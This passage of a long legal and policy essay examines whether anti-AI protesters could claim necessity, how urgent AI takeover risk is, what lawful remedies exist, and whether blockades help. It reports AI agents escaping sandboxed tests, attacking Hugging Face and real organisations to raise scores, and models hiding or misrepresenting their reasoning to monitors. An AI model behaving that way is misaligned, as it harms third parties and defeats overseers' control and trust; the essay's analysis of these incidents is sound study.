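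The judge had reason to withhold the necessity defence because the California Court of Appeal had rejected it some weeks earlier in the *Hsiung* animal-rights case. But that ruling also allowed a narrower defence to trespass with intent to interfere with a business. A defendant may argue that he believed in good faith, though mistakenly, that necessity made his conduct lawful, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. Kaufmyn faced the same charge, but Hsiung had written opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor, which are better evidence of good faith than Kaufmyn's speech at the door.

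### How strong was her case?

In California, a defendant who claims necessity must prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, and honestly and reasonably believed the act was necessary. She must also not have helped bring about the emergency, and Kaufmyn clearly did not.

In November 2025 she told reporters that the emergency, as she and her co-defendants saw it, was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke for her on the first day of the trial, said the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". She could also use Robinson's point about the last opportunity to act, since Reichstadter said that nobody knows how close the edge of the cliff is. Unlike the climate protesters, she could cite a warning from the other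 side, Altman's statement that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us".

A prosecutor would answer that Altman was describing a worst case and gave no date for it. A gun at someone's head can go off at any second, but nobody claimed that OpenAI was about to release a lethal system that Saturday. The protesters had also planned their action, choosing the day and bringing a chain and a bullhorn. Judge Lamperson found no emergency on similar facts in Nanaimo, although the evidence of danger there was much less disputed.

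Her case would have been somewhat better a year and a half later. In August 2026, Connor Leahy, who runs the American arm of the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that a swarm of AI systems at OpenAI had recently broken out of a secure environment and attacked another company. But the jury had convicted Kaufmyn two months earlier, and in any case it would have had to judge her belief by what she could have known in February 2025.

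Kaufmyn had a legal alternative a few feet away, on the sidewalk. The defence could reply that a protest there would have been useless. But even Washington's generous test would ask someone who pleads futility for the sort of history that Ward and Taylor could show. Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024, and the group was blocking doors by September of that year. Leahy also said that most people he talks to in Congress had not heard about the risks from superintelligence and were often very concerned when they did. If that is right, lawful persuasion had hardly started when Kaufmyn sat down. She could point out that the courts offered little help, since Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful that anyone could sue to stop AI before a disaster.

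The comparison of dangers is the strongest part of her case, since it sets a padlock on a closed office against an AI catastrophe. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety", and a chained exit could certainly trap someone in a fire. The account of the evidence from Jenkins's office, however, mentions no injury and nobody stuck inside. But as with Arridge's pipelines, stakes this high would make far worse acts proportionate too.

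The defence is weakest on whether she could reasonably have believed that the blockade was necessary. Chaining the door of an empty office stopped nobody from working on AI. The three 2024 blockades for which Stop AI's founders faced trial would have been better test cases because they all fell on working days, although OpenAI's computers would have kept running even then. If a blockade caused little disruption, it was harder to prove that it interfered with a business, but also harder to argue that it prevented anything. The defendants admitted that they had stopped OpenAI's operations, which made interference easier to prove but let them argue that the blockade had prevented something.

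Kaufmyn said she wanted to "sound the alarm", and Reichstadter boasted that the blockades had attracted attention around the world. A court could object, as Judge Connolly did in Minnesota, that publicity would avert the harm only if other people then acted. The defence's best reply is that companies race to build superintelligence because the public hasn't noticed, so an act that makes people notice reduces the danger. But Kaufmyn would then need to show that breaking the law gets more useful attention than obeying it, and Stop AI's record is poor evidence for that. Reichstadter made headlines with a hunger strike that broke no law, while only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial.

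Altman's testimony would probably not have made Kaufmyn's necessity defense succeed. He could have told the jury how bad the worst case is, but that was never her main difficulty. Under *Bailey*, a judge could exclude his testimony if her evidence on legal alternatives was too weak. An acquittal also would not have bound other courts.

Her supporters mostly object instead to unequal treatment. Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, reports that the physicist Max Tegmark found it farcical that a 69-year-old should go to jail for non-violent protest while the heads of AI companies, who say their products may cause extinction, do not. This fails as an argument for acquittal, because other people's recklessness doesn't make chaining a door any more useful in preventing harm. It is a better argument for a lighter sentence, since Ward and the Delta 5 were punished less severely.

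### The extinction testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

While Kaufmyn waited for a verdict, a federal judge across the bay in Oakland was deciding how much another jury should hear about AI extinction. Elon Musk, who invested $38 million in OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and his top deputy of turning a charity into a money-making business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's expert witness was Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. On 30 April 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

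Musk's lawyer, Steve Molo, protested that the jury ought to know about risks that scientists accept. He had a decent argument on relevance, because Musk testified that he had conceived OpenAI as a counterweight to Google since AI might "kill everyone", and the danger therefore helps explain the charity's purpose. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the claims were about a breach of charitable trust and that she would not let the trial get sidetracked. Jurors could understand that the founders were afraid without deciding whether they were right. An eminent professor telling them that everyone might die could also have swayed them on questions outside his expertise, which is a normal reason for American judges to exclude testimony.

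The ruling was about what belonged in that trial. "There are risks, sure," the judge told Molo, and added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about them. She also said Russell could testify to the risks she had "found credible", which gives some support to citing her as a sceptic, because it suggests that she had sorted through his list and left extinction off it. But she said it before the day's hearing began, while settling the limits of one expert's testimony, and no party had asked her to decide how likely extinction is.

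The verdict did not address the question either. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding and dismissed his claims.

The judge's reason for excluding the testimony in Musk's case would not apply in a protester's trial. A defendant who pleads necessity has to prove a grave and urgent danger, so evidence about extinction is relevant to that defence, though it was not relevant to Musk's claim. A judge who wanted to exclude Russell's testimony from Kaufmyn's trial would have needed another ground, most likely that Kaufmyn had a lawful alternative, which is the ground Judge Howard used against the Delta 5.

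### Marches, hunger strikes and sit-ins

Most protest against AI companies is lawful. Around the time OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier of AI, hundreds of people marched outside the offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Protesters also chanted outside the Oakland courthouse during Musk's trial.

Several people have gone on hunger strike. In 2025 Reichstadter refused food for 30 days outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter ended the strike when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Others held a similar protest outside Google DeepMind in London that year. Dazed magazine reported that some of the company's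 researchers stopped to talk, but many more walked past looking at the ground.

On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. This gap doesn't prove that they disbelieve their own forecasts, since they may take the danger seriously and doubt that such measures would help. A hunger strike on a public sidewalk isn't drastic action in the sense defined at the start, because it breaks no law and injures only the striker.

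Non-violent law-breaking has spread beyond Stop AI. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed and arrested (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Protesters against data centres have also been arrested across the United States. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes those arrested as ordinary people taking a stand in their own communities. A protester who objects to a data centre's noise or water use can point to a harm that a court can measure, so she would find it easier than Kaufmyn to show imminence. She would still have to explain why she could not fight the building through a planning hearing or a lawsuit.

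### Arrests for violence

In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of attacking Altman's home, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). About two days later they arrested two more people after somebody fired a gun near the property, though it was unclear whether the shooting was related to Altman.

Some people online blamed the attack on those who warn that AI may cause extinction. Fortune reported that the man police arrested had written a manifesto containing that warning, but the magazine also pointed to a much broader anger about jobs and the environment that had been building for years.

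Whoever attacked the house could use very little of Kaufmyn's defence. Her best point was that the office she put a lock on was empty, whereas a home may have people asleep in it. Force against Altman himself would have to be justified as defence of others, and even Allhoff and Alexander, who drop the imminence requirement, would ask for strong evidence about this particular man. Altman's remark about the worst case shows that he knew of a risk, not that he was attacking anyone.

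## Whether the danger from AI is imminent and lawful means are exhausted

Kaufmyn had to argue from what people knew about AI in February 2025. A protester on trial for something done in December 2026 could offer much better evidence of urgency, including a warning from a member of the board that oversees OpenAI.

Whether that evidence makes the danger imminent depends on four questions: when the harm would come, how likely it is, whether a particular act by a particular party would cause it, and whether there is time to prevent it lawfully. The answer to one does not settle the others. In Robinson's example, a kidnapper will kill his captive in a week, so the harm is likely but not close. Pulling the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers risks a harm that is close but unlikely. If thousands of factories poison a river, the harm may be close and certain, yet closing any one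 factory would save nobody. The crew of the leaking ship have two days before it capsizes but much less time to turn back. The evidence about AI bears mostly on the timing and likelihood of harm, while the defences depend at least as much on who would cause it and whether there is time to prevent it lawfully.

### The case for urgency

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent the method companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, later ran the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and ordinary people or presidents can no more stop them than one citizen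 could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely, though not certain, that many people would die.

Paul Christiano said that if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". In an interview a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies go full speed ahead. These estimates are consistent because the coin flip assumes full speed and he expects much of the risk to fall later in the three years. A steady 10% a year would add up to 27% over that period, while a coin flip needs about 21% a year. He also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year unless the industry slows down.

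Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the evaluation group METR had found Anthropic developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, even though Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

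*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

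Christiano knows the technology as well as almost anyone. He sits on the board of OpenAI's parent, and his warning is bad for the company, although he spoke as a private citizen. But his estimate is only one person's, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano admitted few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now. The employees' fears are widespread but anonymous, and nobody gave Mills a date.

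### Agents that have already broken out

The best evidence for urgency that does not depend on a forecast is an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that act on their own, could exploit 898 real software flaws. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment, but they shared access to a software package service that OpenAI had misconfigured. They used it to exchange messages and, on 9 July, to reach the open internet. Some 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, looking for material that would raise their test scores. According to the state's complaint, as reported in YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer after the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and did not announce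 until five days later that the agents were its own.

Other laboratories had smaller failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration mistake they did have access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as bad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the safeguards that come with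 Anthropic's publicly released models.

Agents have escaped from tests and attacked strangers' computers, so the risk of another escape is no longer speculative, but the risk of a takeover still is. Nobody has reported that the agents in July had any goal beyond better scores, and Hugging Face survived the incident. The incidents support one premise of Christiano's argument, that companies cannot reliably contain the systems they have. His other main premise, that far more capable systems will exist within one to three years, is still a forecast.

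### The evidence for more time

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is the risk that a model pursues the wrong goals where a lot depends on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review,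 but it removed nothing.

If the danger is low because the models are weak, it rises as they improve, and both companies already have much stronger models than the ones they sell. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So METR's work is good evidence that people were not in immediate danger last summer, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

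Forecasters disagree far more than the reviewers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe from a panel of experts, who answered in May and June, with the median estimate of four leading AI models, which answered on 10 September. For the AI models, the institute defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. In July, an AI model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark. But a benchmark can score only questions with known answers, so this result is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts something that has never happened.

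| Who | What they forecast | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues at full speed | November 2029 | About 50% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Expert panel | AI-caused catastrophe | 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel | AI-caused catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |
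| Four AI models | AI-caused catastrophe | September 2027 | 0.01% |
| Four AI models | AI-caused catastrophe | End of 2030 | 0.47% |
| Four AI models | AI-caused catastrophe | End of 2050 | 6% |

Christiano's one-year estimate is a thousand times the AI models'. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. But even if only one takeover in ten did, his estimate would still be a hundred times theirs. The dates also matter, because the experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face, and both sets of forecasts predate the run of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano.

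Loose wording makes the spread look even wider. The institute attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a 25% chance of human extinction, whereas the lawyers now suing his company quote him as giving that chance to things going "really, really badly". International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a study whose respondents gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe within five years, but a million deaths was enough to count as one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific although no data support them. That criticism is fair, and it applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%, because there are no past cases of building superintelligence from which to work out how often it goes wrong.

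Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe matters less for governments than for private people. Even a 0.01% chance of an event that kills 800 million people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify inspections and safety rules. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Somebody who wants to break a law against harming others needs a much stronger case. When informed people's estimates differ a thousandfold, anyone who acts on the highest has to explain why the lower ones are wrong.

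### Whether three years is imminent

A harm with a 10% chance of arriving at some point in the next year is not imminent in the ordinary legal sense. Webster's formula required a threat that left "no moment for deliberation", and a three-year forecast leaves ample time to deliberate. Judge Lamperson refused the Nanaimo climate protesters the necessity defence because they had time to choose how to respond, even though he accepted that the peril was on the verge of happening.

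Steinhoff's version of imminence is easier for an alarmed person to satisfy, because only the attack has to be imminent and the injury can come later. If a company were about to start the training run that made a takeover unavoidable, it would not matter that the takeover was three years off, just as the victim of the slow-acting ray gun need not wait ten years to defend himself. But the man with the ray gun is deliberately firing at someone. A company that starts a training run means to make a product, and on Christiano's own one-year figure it will probably not cause a takeover in that time. Ferzan would add that training a model isn't an act of aggression, however soon the result. The International Court of Justice's remark about distant perils doesn't help either, because the court required them to be certain and inevitable. Christiano hopes that governments will step in to slow AI development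 sharply.

The evidence is most useful to people who think imminence is only a sign of necessity. Robinson, Allhoff and Alexander would all ask when the last chance to prevent the harm runs out, and much of what Christiano says is about that. He thinks companies cannot safely slow down later unless they secure their systems first, since a rival could steal the systems and race ahead. Constantin reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the security would take at least months, perhaps six to twelve. If he is right, the last good opportunity may come in 2027 even if the harm doesn't come until 2029.

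That is a serious argument for haste, but it concerns what companies and governments should do. A private citizen who accepts it would believe that time is short, but she still wouldn't know whom to stop or how. She would need to know both even if she made her decision by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its magnitude.

### What a specific threat would look like

Christiano describes a trajectory that several companies share, and the employees in Mills's report don't say which model will do what, or when. In Alexander's missile silo example, by contrast, the special forces know who the soldier is, what order he will receive and when the launch will happen.

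An equivalent AI case might involve a named company that plans to start a particular training run next week, or to connect a finished model to the internet. Written test results show that this model, or its immediate predecessor, escapes its controls and then does serious harm, and nobody has fixed the fault. Independent experts agree on how the planned step would lead to mass death. The executives have read the results and are going ahead anyway.

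The date and the name would show that somebody is about to do something dangerous. The test results would partly replace a guess at the probability with a measurement, and the experts would connect the act to the harm. What the executives knew matters because, on Alexander's account, their liability to any defensive harm depends on the risk they believe they are imposing.

No publicly known case as of December 2026 comes close to an imminent catastrophe that lawful means could not stop, but the July attack shows how part of such a case might look. If an OpenAI engineer had understood on 8 July that the agents could reach one another through the misconfigured service, the engineer would have known which models were dangerous, which test they were in and what was wrong with it. California alleges that the company had missed or ignored warnings for six weeks. But the impending harm was a break-in,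 not a catastrophe, and the engineer could have asked a manager to stop the test or reported it to the authorities.

The more specific a threat is, the harder it is to argue that only a crime could have stopped it. A dated plan and a damning test report are what a judge would need to grant an emergency order, or a regulator to intervene. To justify breaking the law, whoever held that evidence would have to show that officials had seen it and refused to act, or that the dangerous step was hours away. Even then, an insider would have most reason to break the rules that keep the report secret. Such a threat gives no reason to hurt anybody, since a company can decide to halt a training run.

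Outsiders will seldom have evidence like this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. A worried member of the public therefore cannot check either alarming or reassuring claims. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but it doesn't help a defendant, who has to prove the danger with evidence she actually had.

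### The lawful routes in December 2026

Congress has the most powerful lawful route and has not used it. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

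*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
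- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

None of these is law. When this Congress ends in early January, bills that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

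The White House has moved faster, though largely by agreement. Hashim and colleagues say that the administration already in effect requires approval before release. Companies including Anthropic have signed an accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified at a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". His written statement is published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

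People inside the industry have also campaigned. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. METR has found that Anthropic has doubled its speed, which suggests that neither the letter nor Amodei's call has slowed development yet.

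### Suing over a harm that has not happened

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported 27 such incidents. He wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that it has been open with his office and that he appears to have singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has.

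Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, have gone further by seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, drafted in November for the same San Francisco court, relies on a broad California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Much of its evidence comes from the companies themselves, such as Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists AI agents' attempts on a university library, an Australian government health database and Georgia's vote counts.

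Lawyers told Law360 that they doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, and there are good reasons for that doubt. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs whose injury is actual or imminent, so the imminence requirement that defeats protesters can defeat lawsuits too. California's courts are less strict, but since 2004 private plaintiffs under the state's unfair competition statute have had to show that they lost money or property. A state attorney general does not have to show this, which makes Bonta's the stronger suit. A judge would also have to decide what to order. A court can supervise an order that a company contain its agents during tests, but enforcing an order not to build anything that might kill everyone would require the court to run an industry.

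Both suits are based on past events. Whether or not the courts accept them, this approach is probably the best way to bring the larger danger before a judge, because the failures that let agents into Hugging Face are among those that would matter in a takeover. Courts can also grant injunctions quickly. After environmental groups challenged 77 of the leases in the auction that DeChristopher disrupted, a federal court blocked those leases in about a month.

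If judges dismissed the suits because the harm was too remote, a protester could fairly complain that one court had told her it was too early to sue, while another might convict her because she could have sued. The criminal court would answer that she could still lobby Congress. In Washington State, at least, a dismissed lawsuit would count towards the history of futile attempts that lets a defendant argue necessity to a jury.

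### Too slow

On Christiano's figures, the objection that all of this will come too late may be true. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, nearly two years after his lectures. By then, the year to which he gives a 10% risk would be over, as would most of his three-year period. Hashim and colleagues, who like the bill, call its delay its biggest problem. A public nuisance case can also take years if it goes to trial and appeal.

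Companies also have the money and influence to weaken whatever rules result. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill would make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic might say that this protects companies from officials' guesses, but an imminence requirement makes much less sense for a regulator, whose job is to act before the danger is imminent, than for a private person with a grievance.

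The claim that lawful means are too slow is a prediction, and so far the evidence for it is thin. In December 2026 the two lawsuits are a few weeks old, and two of the three proposals in Congress are a few days old. Between July and December, Congress went from having no bill of this strength to having three, and the White House set a deadline for outside audits. The measures that would matter most in an emergency are also the fastest, since a halting order needs no 18-month delay and a judge can issue an injunction in days. Hearings and deadlines are not results, as the doubling of Anthropic's speed shows, but it is too early to say that Congress or the courts have failed.

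Christiano gives some of the highest estimates in the table, and he has responded with lectures, interviews and a seat on a board. He told Patel that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pause, one would be reasonably likely to happen, so on his account a great deal depends on persuading a few thousand people. Lawful persuasion is slower for an ordinary citizen, who isn't offered a board seat or ninety minutes on a popular podcast, but it isn't futile, since she can join or fund the groups that are already suing, or press her representative to back one of the bills.

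These judgements could change in a year. If the companies ignore the deadline for auditors, the judges throw out both lawsuits and the new Congress lets the bills die, a protester in late 2027 could point to a history of failed attempts. She would have a much better claim that she had no lawful alternative, but she would still have to show that breaking the law could achieve what those attempts had not.

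## Whether drastic action would reduce the danger, and who may judge

AI researchers and local people protested at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026, and police arrested some of the protesters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). The protest did not stop the trading. Whether breaking the law could make a catastrophe less likely depends partly on how many companies are building the same technology.

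### One company among several

A blockade reduces the danger directly only if it delays the dangerous system. Suppose company A would build that system in 20 months and company B in 23. Stopping A for a year would delay the system by three months, because B would then build it first. Closing A's offices for a day would delay it by a day at most, and less if A's computers kept running. If B is more reckless than A, the year-long stoppage would also mean that the more reckless company builds the system first.

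Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, made the same argument after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026), he argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would join other companies, and if a government ruined one company, the others would buy its chips.

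Yudkowsky says that shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. He contrasts this with campaigns in which a small success does a little good. People who stop one coal-fired power station from being built, for example, leave a little less carbon dioxide in the air.

Some of his readers thought he was too dismissive of local efforts. A delay could matter a great deal if governments were about to sign a treaty and needed three more months. But an activist would have to know that a treaty was close and be confident that her act wouldn't disrupt the negotiations. A law is also a much better way to gain time, because it can delay A, B and C together.

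### What blockades do to public opinion

So a blockade has to work mainly by getting people who hear about it to press for laws. Many activists hope for a *radical flank effect*, in which a disruptive group makes moderate groups in the same movement look more reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

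In the first experiment, participants read about two animal rights groups. Some learned that the first group held marches and teach-ins. Others learned that it blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was peaceful.

Participants who had read about the radical tactics gave the peaceful group an average support score of 5.25, compared with 5.01 among the rest. In the second experiment, about the climate movement, the scores were 73.2 and 69.3 on a different scale. Both differences are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support because of them as the peaceful group gained.

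The researchers acknowledge that their design makes the effect more likely to appear, since people who read about two groups within a few minutes are likely to compare them. The description of the radical group also combines blocked roads with calls for violence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a peaceful blockade.

Evidence from a real campaign avoids that problem. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway for a week. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, asked 1,415 people the same questions shortly before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the study in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth.

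Support for climate policies also rose, but the increase was not linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil. The researchers attribute it mostly to news coverage of COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which began the day before the protests. The summit may also explain some of the extra support for Friends of the Earth. The researchers also found weak signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked climate groups becoming slightly more hostile to climate policies.

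Newer studies mostly find that blockades make people like the protesters less, but differ on how blockades affect support for the cause. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys and two experiments in Germany. Ordinary demonstrations increased sympathy for the climate movement, while blockades and attacks on artworks reduced it, especially among left-leaning people. Neither kind of protest changed support for climate policy much.

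Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. But the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme tactics lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax, and it found no radical flank effect.

All these studies concern climate or animals, and there are reasons to expect different results for AI. The radical flank effect depends on people telling radicals from moderates, and Social Change Lab suspects it works best in large movements, where the difference is clear. Many people have probably never heard of either Stop AI, whose members block doors, or PauseAI, whose American branch requires volunteers to obey the law.

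*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by actively distancing themselves from radicals. If the same is true of AI activism, a blockade by a more radical group might help PauseAI most when PauseAI condemns it.

AI campaigners may also gain more from publicity than climate campaigners do, because fewer people know about the danger they fear. If most members of Congress have never heard the case against superintelligence, as Connor Leahy suggests, they could learn of it from news coverage of a protest. This is the best argument for a peaceful blockade, but a hunger strike or a large march can also attract attention without breaking the law.

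### What violence does to public opinion

The evidence about violence comes from different studies and is less favorable to the people who use it. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, examined protests led by black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963.

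Measuring the effect of violent protest is harder, because places that had riots may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Wasow used rainfall to get around this. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots broke out in many cities, but rain kept people indoors in some of them. Rain that month should have had no other effect on how people voted in November, so a difference between wet and dry places is probably due to the riots. Wasow estimates that violent protest moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the election.

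He argues that the difference came from news coverage. Newspapers wrote about rights when the police attacked peaceful marchers, but about disorder when protesters used violence, whatever the police had done.

This evidence is about riots in the 1960s. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics have changed greatly since then, and that the destruction in the 1960s was on a far larger scale than today's. Wasow's main data on violence also exclude events with fewer than 30 participants, so they do not cover an attack by one person.

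More recent evidence points the same way, but less strongly. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, studied 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022. Most produced a lot of online activity and little else. The protests after the police killing of George Floyd were an exception, and increased support for the Democrats and legislative work on race. Protests generally caused a backlash only when they turned violent.

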